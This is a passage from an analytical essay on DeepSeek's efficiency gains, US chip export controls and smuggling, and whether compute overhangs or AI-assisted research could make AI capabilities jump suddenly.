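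Defenders of the controls replied that DeepSeek had bought most of its chips before the rules became strict. Allen's testimony explains how. The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links to other chips. Officials assumed that Chinese customers would have to settle for the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design a replacement. But Nvidia's chips contain fuses for disabling faulty parts after manufacture. The company blew some of these fuses to slow the links on its existing chips without reducing their processing power. It could then legally sell the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800.

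Former officials told Allen that the government had recognised the problem by December 2022, but it didn't change the rules until October 2023. In the intervening year, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and its parent company had bought 10,000 A100s before any restrictions applied.

RAND asked what would have happened if the first export rules had worked. DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which is 6.7 times slower than the H100 at arithmetic. On the same number of chips, V3's 54 days of pretraining would have taken about a year, though probably somewhat less, because V3's chips spent part of their time waiting for data and slower chips would wait less. DeepSeek could also have bought several times as many H20s and finished on schedule at a higher price. Stricter rules would therefore have delayed V3 or made it more expensive without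 preventing it.

RAND also rejected the idea that scarcity had helped. It argued that if it had, start-ups with very few chips would lead the field, rather than companies that have invested more than $500 million in chips. The origins of V3's methods also suggest that scarcity mattered less than critics thought. Allen thought the H800 and smuggling gave some merit to the claim that the controls had failed, but he considered it wrong to conclude that high-performance AI no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips.

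Amodei defended the controls on the grounds that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips. He expected such AI to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips did not show whether the controls could keep China from getting millions, because the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands. In his view, smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, but hiding $10 billion would be hard. He also predicted that the controls would greatly widen the gap between American and Chinese clusters in the next generation.

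A Chinese engineer's reply to Amodei circulated widely in China and is translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek's work was no miracle, saying that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have achieved the same result in 2024 or 2025 by following a known path. The engineer also conceded that the controls make chips harder to get and may delay some breakthroughs, but argued that they can't stop progress in China. On this view, AI resembles energy or cloud computing more than nuclear weapons, so supply chains, capital and Chinese hardware will eventually get around any barrier.

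Amodei would accept much of that, but the two disagree about how much a delay matters. Amodei argued that AI systems will eventually help build better ones, so a temporary lead could become a lasting one. If he is right, a delay of a year or two at the critical time could decide who leads. If AI instead spreads the way cloud computing did, China would lose some money and little else from the same delay.

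DeepSeek said it was short of chips. Besides Liang Wenfeng's complaint about the bans, Mok cites a report that the company acknowledged a fourfold disadvantage in compute. A company with smuggled chips would have a reason to exaggerate a shortage, but DeepSeek repeated the complaint later, in papers where it had to explain weaknesses in its own models.

### Two effects of the same improvement

More than a year before V3's release, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) described how better methods could help small developers without large ones losing their lead. It distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given capability becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a more capable model, so the developers with the most chips reach capabilities that nobody had before.

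Suppose a new capability requires $10^{26}$ FLOP with this year's methods, and methods become 10x more efficient each year. Three developers keep their training compute fixed at $3 \times 10^{25}$, $3 \times 10^{24}$ and $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The table gives their effective compute, measured in this year's methods.

| Year | Large company | Smaller company | Research group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $3 \times 10^{23}$ |
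| 1 | $3 \times 10^{26}$ (reaches it) | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 2 | $3 \times 10^{27}$ | $3 \times 10^{26}$ (reaches it) | $3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 3 | $3 \times 10^{28}$ | $3 \times 10^{27}$ | $3 \times 10^{26}$ (reaches it) |

Every developer eventually gets the capability, but the large company gets it first and always has ten times the effective compute of the next developer. The compute gap therefore becomes a time lag, just as V3's compute savings could be converted into years of progress. A tenfold gap is a lag of one year if methods improve 10x a year, and about two years if they improve 3x a year. If export controls widened the gap from 10x to 30x, the lag would grow from 12 months to about 18 at the faster rate, and from about 25 to 37 at the slower one. The engineer and Amodei could both accept these numbers.

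Pilz and colleagues list several reasons why the real lag may differ. The gap widens because large companies have usually increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. Releasing a model openly or training on its outputs narrows it. Followers can also catch up when performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute improves them very little. Benchmarks also have ceilings, so once the leaders score close to 100% on a mathematics test, a follower can nearly match their score while remaining well behind on harder work.

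V3's main innovations both widen access to AI and improve the largest models. Epoch AI expected latent attention, the new load balancing and shared experts to help even at the largest scale, whereas training a small model on a larger one's outputs mostly widens access. Nvidia's biggest customers could therefore also benefit from the methods that frightened its investors, unless they already had them.

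### What happened after the rules changed

The controls tightened and then loosened after January 2025. The government restricted the H20 that April and relented in the summer. In December, it allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip.

| Date | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on processing power and link speed | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 instead |
| October 2023 | New limits covering the A800 and H800 | Nvidia sold the H20 instead |
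| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | A possible cost to Nvidia of $5.5 billion |
| Summer 2025 | H20 sales allowed to resume | Nvidia could again sell a chip suited to running models |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | About 40,000 chips delivered by November 2026 |

The last figure is an estimate from *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). It is small compared with the millions of chips Amodei had in mind, so Chinese companies still had limited legal access to the best hardware for most of 2026.

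*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model matched GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks but had less world knowledge than leading closed models such as Gemini 3.0 Pro. The paper attributes the gap to "fewer total training FLOPs" and announces plans to use more pretraining compute. V3.2 also needed more tokens than those models to produce answers of the same quality, and the extra tokens took additional compute to generate.

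DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the company's own evaluations. On reasoning tests, the strongest version beat all earlier open models and matched the best closed ones on many measures. It set a record among open models for general knowledge but trailed the leading closed models on broad tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. These results fit the account by Pilz and colleagues, since reasoning tests are close to their ceilings and knowledge depends heavily on the size of the pretraining run.

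The American stock market hardly reacted to V4. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest effects were on Chinese companies. Shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, rose 10%, while those of DeepSeek's competitors MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 9%. Investors apparently took V4 as good news for a chipmaker and bad news for rival developers, more or less the reverse of their reaction to R1.

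DeepSeek also needed more chips to run V4, even though the model was more efficient. A note from the company, quoted in China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened*, says that a lack of high-end computing power severely limited how much traffic the larger version could handle. DeepSeek expected to cut its price substantially once Huawei shipped large numbers of new Ascend 950 systems later in the year.

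Huawei's chips can partly replace Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three to five Huawei Ascend 950s when running models, but eight to ten when training them. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but didn't say which stage. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. TrendForce reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its older Ascend 910C chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and that production capacity remained the main bottleneck.

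The strongest evidence for the Chinese engineer's view comes from Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, which said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham puts the run at about $10^{25}$ FLOP, three times as much as V3, and finds the claim technically plausible. So by late 2026 the controls could not keep Chinese companies from training a model on V3's scale or somewhat above it. But LongCat performed well below the best American models. Cunningham also estimates that a run about twice its size would take 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950s, compared with around five days on the same number of GB300s.

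### Did the gap widen?

In January 2025, Amodei said DeepSeek had come close to matching American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Allen compared DeepSeek's models with the best American ones of summer 2024, which implies a lag of about half a year. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models and open models in general, many of which are Chinese, still trailed by a roughly constant interval on its combined benchmark index.

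Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that by early December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by Moonshot, led the open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. The best open models still trailed the leading closed ones by some months.

A lag of 6 to 10 months is shorter than expected from a tenfold gap in compute, even with methods improving 10x a year. This is partly because the tenfold figure compares company budgets, and training runs differed by less. Chinese companies also read American research, and may have made several-fold savings by training on American models' outputs. Benchmark scores probably also overstate their models' abilities, if developers tuned the models to the tests.

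Amodei's prediction of a much wider gap had not clearly come true by spring 2026. Epoch AI thought the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and that the gap in total compute had probably changed little. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and could widen as American companies built data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, had already said that the gap with the United States might be widening.

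None of this shows how far behind China would have been without the controls. CyberScoop reports that Allen himself raised that question at a congressional hearing in April 2025, when others cited China's progress as evidence that the controls had failed. A constant lag could mean that the controls did nothing, or that they kept China from catching up.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The comparison is harder still because some chips reached China despite the export controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged that smuggled chips were reaching China. He said Nvidia had followed the export rules but couldn't control what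 happened to its chips further down the supply chain.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Grunewald reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Chinese companies over the internet from data centres in Southeast Asia, which is generally legal. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and couldn't locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

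Other evidence suggests a larger trade. Two people told The Information that a former Megaspeed executive had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though mismatched customs records can have innocent causes. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports a much higher analyst estimate of up to 1.5 million smuggled chips.

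Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, blocking both would roughly double the compute gap. That would add about four months to the lag if methods improve 10x a year, or about eight months if they improve 3x a year. The effect would be smaller if Chinese companies could replace some of the lost chips with Huawei's.

These reports weaken Amodei's claim that smuggling could not reach a scale that mattered. He thought $10 billion of trade would be hard to hide, and one alleged network may have handled three quarters of that. The reports also make the lag observed in 2026 weak evidence of what well-enforced controls would achieve, because nobody has tried them.

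Chinese companies' demand for restricted chips is evidence against the idea that DeepSeek had made advanced chips unnecessary. DeepSeek published its methods in December 2024, so other Chinese developers could read them. Chinese companies still kept spending billions of dollars to rent restricted chips abroad or buy them from smugglers. They would have had little reason to go to that trouble if they could do without the chips.

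### Where the savings went

Cheaper training left few chips idle in the ordinary sense of the word. Spending by the four largest American buyers nearly tripled in two years, Microsoft was waiting for capacity, and DeepSeek had to restrict traffic to its best model. The compute used in the largest training runs also kept growing by about five times a year. Companies seem to have used the savings about as fast as they found them to train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users.

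Chips already in use can still be part of a hardware overhang, if the term covers every chip that a company could quickly move into its largest training run. OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs in 2024. By postponing experiments, it could have made its largest run several times bigger without buying more compute. A company that believed it was close to a decisive advance might accept that delay.

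Spending figures also can't show how quickly American companies adopted DeepSeek's methods. A company that took six months to start using a better method in its largest training run would have had algorithmic slack for those six months, even if all its chips were in use.

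## Does the episode show that early scaling left an overhang?

DeepSeek's success could mean that years of ever larger training runs left a great deal of unused ability in the chips already installed. Companies that scaled early to prevent a sudden jump would then have made one possible. That argument needs five premises:

1. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with far less training compute.
2. Better methods explain the saving.
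3. The leading laboratories lacked those methods.
4. More savings of this size remain, and someone can find them quickly.
5. On the chips now installed, such savings would raise capability abruptly.

All five have to hold. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, should give the whole argument only 33%.

DeepSeek did come close to the best models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, V3 has 133.1, which put it about ten weeks behind the trend for the best models without reasoning training at its release. R1 has 139.7, about two months behind the trend for the best reasoning models. The compute saving was large compared with Meta's biggest model, but less clear compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Better methods, mainly the mixture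 of experts, probably explain most of the saving, even if copying helped. The other three premises are much weaker.

### Did the leaders lack these methods?

OpenAI and Google reportedly used mixtures of experts already, and Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was six months behind the leaders in efficiency. Both are indirect evidence. What the leaders did next is a better test, because DeepSeek had published its methods by January 2025 and any laboratory that lacked them could have used them that year.

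The size of the gain to expect follows from the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, on which the index is based. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit is about 24 points. Capability rises by $0.168 \ln m$ units when a method multiplies effective compute by $m$, which gives

$$\text{gain in index points} \approx 24 \times 0.168 \times \ln m \approx 4 \ln m$$

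A leader that switched from Meta's methods to ones 11.5 times as efficient would gain about 10 points on top of its ordinary progress. The factor of 4 is uncertain, and estimates from different Llama generations imply gains of 6 to 12 points.

The best score rose 12.4 points, from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. That is slightly less than the average of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. An extra 10 points on top of that average should have been visible. The simplest explanation for its absence is that the leading laboratories already had equivalents of most of what DeepSeek published, though some may have adopted the methods slowly or found that they helped less in larger runs.

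### Was there a jump when reasoning training spread?

Reasoning training is a better test of the overhang argument than V3, because the leading companies lacked it before 2024. It was cheap and worked on base models they had already trained, and they owned enormous numbers of chips. If a new method can make capability jump on existing hardware, this one should have done so.

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the record-setting reasoning models since September 2024.

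| | Without reasoning training | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per year | 6 | 14 |
| Level of the trend on 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 |

On the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the second line was 4.7 points above the first. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old pace, or four months at the new one. By the formula above, it also equals the gain from roughly tripling training compute.

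The first reasoning models did not clearly break from the old trend. Their scores, 135.8 and 136.6, were both within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next model without reasoning training. The full version of o1 scored about three and a half points above that interval in December.

The faster pace mattered more than the initial step. By June 2026, the reasoning trend was about 18 points above where the old trend would have been. The initial step accounts for about a quarter of that gap and the faster pace for the rest.

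Epoch AI has given different dates for the change. An earlier analysis, which it extended back to December 2021, found that progress sped up in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists a revision to the index's statistical model in November 2026, so the exact figures may change.

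METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provides a second measure, called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In a 2025 paper, METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI found that this growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time to about five months.

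Ho, Denain and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts their capability scores into time horizons. It gives about 7 minutes for GPT-4o, 46 minutes for o1 and three hours for GPT-5. These values come from the same benchmark scores as the index, so they don't confirm it independently. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 14-hour tasks half the time, but only one-hour tasks 80% of the time.

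Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such changes were real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later models. On the capability index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was two separate lines, with a one-off jump between them and the second two to three times as steep as the first. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data can't rule out a gradual change. On a fourth measure, built from unusual programming tasks, a single straight line fitted best. Models get five attempts at those tasks and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories had not trained for.

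The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Progress in those subjects could be abrupt. R1 scored 6.6 points above V3 on the index, less than six months of progress at the new pace, but its score on the AIME mathematics competition was double V3's. A jump in one ability can therefore be hard to see in an average over many benchmarks, and a single dangerous ability, such as hacking, might be enough to cause harm.

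Progress stayed fast for nearly two years. If companies had only been using up a fixed amount of slack, it should have jumped and then slowed to its old pace. Part of the reason may be that spending on reinforcement learning started near zero, which left companies room to move chips into it year after year. This spread out a gain that might have come at once if they had known from the start how to use a hundred thousand chips for reinforcement learning.

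A second possible jump came in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Todd reports that Mythos made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index, though outsiders estimated that it was on trend on Epoch AI's version. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. By the formula above, five times the training compute would add about 6 points, and Anthropic put Mythos 5.8 points above its earlier trend. If so, the extra gain came from putting more chips into one run rather than from a better method.

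### Are more savings waiting to be found?

In January 2025, the forum post *The Game Board has been Flipped* suggested that just scaling up DeepSeek's methods could yield enormous returns, though it described this as unclear. The usual rate of progress implies that large efficiency gains remain to be found, but the overhang argument also requires that someone find several years' worth of them in a few months.

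DeepSeek's later models are useful evidence because no other company knew its methods better. The table shows, for each model, when Epoch AI's trend for the best reasoning models reached the same score.

| DeepSeek model | Released | Score | Trend reached this score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | November 2024 | 2 months |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | January 2025 | 5 months |
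| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | May 2025 | 7 months |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | July 2025 | 9 months |
| V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | December 2025 | 8 months |

DeepSeek fell further behind its American rivals after R1. That doesn't prove it ran out of ideas, because it also had far fewer chips. But its shortage of chips gave it every reason to look for another tenfold saving, which it could have used to close the gap. If one had been easy to find, a company with DeepSeek's record would probably have found it.

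Better data may be a larger source of savings than new architectures. Epoch AI's review of software progress noted that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and judged better data the most likely reason. This is hard to reconcile with the long-run finding that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold each year, but companies publish too little to resolve the difference. Data also takes work to produce. Laboratories spend billions of dollars on it, including on simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, so nobody can gain several years' worth of data improvements all at once.

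### More chips for a new method to use

Defenders of early scaling worried about idle chips. They did not consider that buying chips early may have created another danger, because a much better method could exploit the hardware the industry had already built.

If a laboratory finds a method ten times as efficient and postpones other work to make its largest run five times as large, its effective compute rises 50-fold, which adds $4 \ln 50 \approx 16$ points to the index. The laboratory could therefore make more than a year of frontier progress in the time a new training run takes, perhaps three months.

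A larger chip stock raises the starting point of this jump but doesn't change its size. On a logarithmic curve, a tenfold multiplier adds about 9 points whether a company has a thousand chips or a million. Sixteen extra points would turn GPT-4 into something like o1, which the world has handled, but the same gain from a model that can already do much of an AI researcher's job could produce something nobody has prepared for.

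A larger stock of chips does increase the jump if the new method works better at larger scale. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6, depending on the estimate, with each tenfold increase in compute. If someone discovered a similar method after runs had grown a hundredfold, its multiplier would be about four to seven times as large as it would have been before that growth, which would add another 6 to 8 points to the jump. More chips also let the company run more copies of the finished model.

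Defenders of early scaling can reply that gains rarely arrive in such large steps. The Decoder reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical leader lasted about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points. A laboratory that finds a small improvement usually puts it into its next model, and rivals soon learn enough to catch up. *The Game Board has been Flipped* itself says that an algorithmic advantage is hard to keep, which makes it unlikely that one company could save up ten improvements and release them together.

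They can also reply that the discoveries depended on scaling. DeepSeek's published experiments on its own five pretraining methods used about 16% as much compute as V3's pretraining, and R1's training worked only because pretraining had produced a strong base model. If the industry had waited, it would have had fewer chips to misuse but also fewer of these methods, and people would have had less time with each generation of models.

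This reply depends on research continuing at about human speed, because small pieces would add up quickly if someone found a hundred of them in a month.

### Do overhang arguments work at all?

Before DeepSeek, people mostly argued about overhangs when they argued about pausing AI. In one forum debate, a defender of the overhang argument imagined a three-year pause on large training runs. Chips might improve fourfold in each of three generations, or 64-fold in total, and methods might improve as much. If the money available for the largest run also doubled every year, the first run after the pause would have

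$$64 \times 64 \times 8 \approx 33{,}000$$

times the effective compute of the last one before it.

By the formula above, that would add about 42 points, or three years of progress at the current pace. The calculation therefore assumes that the pause stops training runs but changes nothing else.

Critics reject that assumption because AI companies pay for much of the chip development, the factories and the research, so a pause would slow all three. Many steps also have to happen in order, so they can't be finished in a few weeks however much companies spend. A pause would also delay dangerous AI if it would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. Defenders reply that chipmakers have other customers, that people would keep using existing models, and that a ban on the largest training runs would leave researchers free to improve methods on small ones.

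The critics' best point is that an overhang is harmful to the extent that it makes takeoff faster. If companies would need two years to use up the overhang, and takeoff would have lasted two years without it, safety researchers would have just as long to work with advanced models.

History offers little support for sudden catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and progress then rushed back to the old trend. None fitted well. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963. Jet engines had improved for military reasons, and once drivers could put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years but still didn't reach the old trend. The article suggests that governments rarely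 lift bans completely, and that a ban drives away both investors and skilled people. Investors might return quickly once it ended, but skilled people would take longer.

That search was for hardware overhangs, but two cases that the author set aside look more like algorithmic ones. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators slowed when existing designs reached their limits and sped up again when engineers found new designs. One generation of optical cable depended on three changes working together, so it came late and brought an unusually large improvement. An AI training method could also come late and bring a large improvement if it were useless until researchers had every part.

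In another exchange, about Sam Altman's plan to expand chip production, one participant argued that pushing every technology forward would leave fewer overhangs of any kind. Another replied that this can't be right in general. If the next century of progress happened overnight, powerful AI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would be as fast as possible. If everyone on Earth instead slept for 20 years, AI would arrive later but takeoff would be no faster. Faster progress slows takeoff only if it uses up what would otherwise accumulate behind a particular bottleneck.

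The case for early scaling assumes that chip supply is the bottleneck. If better methods are the bottleneck, adding chips makes their eventual discovery more powerful. DeepSeek matters to this debate because it seemed to show that a lack of better methods was holding the leaders back. The evidence from 2025 suggests that this was much more true of Meta than of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How much should the release have changed anyone's mind?

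An event supports a hypothesis only if it was more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. Here one hypothesis is that in late 2024 the leading laboratories had several years' worth of savings within quick reach. The alternative is that they had only the ordinary amount, which they would find at the usual rate. The likelihood ratio compares how probable each makes a release like DeepSeek's:

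$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{release} \mid \text{large slack})}{P(\text{release} \mid \text{ordinary trend})}$$

Multiplying the odds someone gave to large slack beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should give afterwards.

If early scaling left a large overhang, a small company would probably find some of it, but perhaps not in those particular months, so 60% seems a fair guess for the probability of an episode like DeepSeek's. The probability is harder to judge if efficiency was only following its ordinary trend. If training costs fall severalfold a year, somebody should match a model from the previous summer at a fraction of its cost. Many developers were also trying. If each of 20 had only a 5% chance of being as efficient as DeepSeek, there was a 64% chance that at least one would succeed, and that one would get the most attention. Epoch AI likewise finds how quickly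 DeepSeek approached o1's performance "less of a mystery" if software improves severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek copied other models' outputs.

The numbers below are illustrative and start from a 20% chance of large slack. The last column also accounts for the absence of a large jump by mid-2026. It assumes this outcome had a 40% chance if there was large slack, because researchers might not have found the slack yet, and an 80% chance if there wasn't.

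| How likely the release was on the ordinary trend | Likelihood ratio | Chance of large slack after the release | Chance after no large jump followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 60% | 43% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 27% | 16% |
| 60% | 1 | 20% | 11% |

Someone who thought that only a company with billions of dollars could build such a model should have changed their mind a great deal. For someone who already knew how fast training costs were falling, a ratio between 1 and 2 is reasonable, so the release was only weak evidence of an overhang, and the uneventful year that followed should have outweighed it.

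The table covers slack that human researchers could find quickly. Automated researchers might find much more, but DeepSeek's release provides almost no evidence about them.

### If AI does the research

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and the better software provides more or better research labour for further improvements, without needing new chips. If it happened, it would make the unrealised gains in existing methods available all at once.

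In the simplest model, doubling the total research ever done multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$, where $r$ is the return on research. With a fixed number of chips, efficiency determines how much research the AI systems can do. Each further doubling requires twice as much new research as the last, but the systems now do $2^r$ times as much per month, so

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last one}} = \frac{2}{2^r} = 2^{1-r}$$

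If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows down.

| Return $r$ | Each doubling takes | If the first takes a year, all later ones finish within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer than the last | never |
| 1.07 | 5% less time | about 20 more years |
| 1.2 | 13% less time | about 7 more years |
| 2 | half the time | 1 more year |

Crossing the threshold is therefore not enough for a sudden jump. The efficiency return that Tadepalli estimated, 1.07, would by itself give a very gentle acceleration, though a first doubling that took a month would shorten everything twelvefold. (No real process would fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time, so the last column only shows how quickly the model runs away.)

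Epoch AI points out two errors in earlier estimates of $r$, one that would make them too low and one that would make them too high. Most are based on methods improving 3x a year. If the true rate is 10x, researchers got about twice as much out of the same work in logarithmic terms, and $r$ should roughly double. But the estimates also attribute to research some gains that came from larger training runs, because some methods save more compute at larger scale. With the number of chips fixed, those gains would stop. If they made up half of past progress, correcting for them would cancel the first correction.

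This is one form of the compute bottleneck. Another is that researchers need chips to test ideas. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Automated researchers might get around both problems by finding methods that save compute at any scale, or by building better tasks for reinforcement learning. The Epoch AI reviewer thinks such methods are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already, and leans towards thinking the bottlenecks are strong. The reviewer still gave about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year, which would equal more than three years of frontier progress by the index's formula.

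By late 2026, there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

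The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

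Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

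Doubling the pace of capability gains requires much more than doubling research. Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and methods improve 10x, so that effective compute grows 50x. Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the pace means effective compute must grow $50^2 = 2{,}500$x a year. Training compute still supplies only 5x, so methods and data must supply the other 500x. At the lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, they would have to supply about 50x.

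If those figures are roughly right, Anthropic had far more room for savings in October 2025 than was evident from V3 ten months earlier. The figures may be too high, because the index favours tasks with clear answers and because some of the gains came from resources that were not available when the year began, such as training data written by newer models. They are still much better evidence than anything DeepSeek did that large savings remain.

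Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more research labour this implies. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. For overall progress to double, compute multipliers have to grow perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the present labour increase at about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

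Such reports deserve some suspicion. Todd noted in the spring that software engineers in an earlier METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Todd also cited Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that Anthropic's researchers were only 1.6 times as productive, when they had reported 4 times. But according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range.

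Even a constant doubled pace would be hard to maintain, because new ideas keep getting harder to find and Anthropic can't hire much faster than before. The help from AI has to keep growing just to prevent a slowdown. If it grows faster than that, the acceleration compounds, and Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The compute bottleneck is the main reason to doubt that extrapolation. Anthropic has been adding chips throughout, so its experience doesn't show what automated researchers could do with a fixed supply.

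Early scaling contributed to this situation in the ways that both its critics and its defenders describe. It produced models good enough to help with research, and it supplied the chips used to run those models and test the ideas they produce. It also meant that people were already using slightly weaker versions of the same systems when the acceleration began, roughly as Altman had hoped in 2023.

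The public may not see a jump when it begins. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress had one step, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The faster pace becomes clear only after adding models Anthropic had not released.
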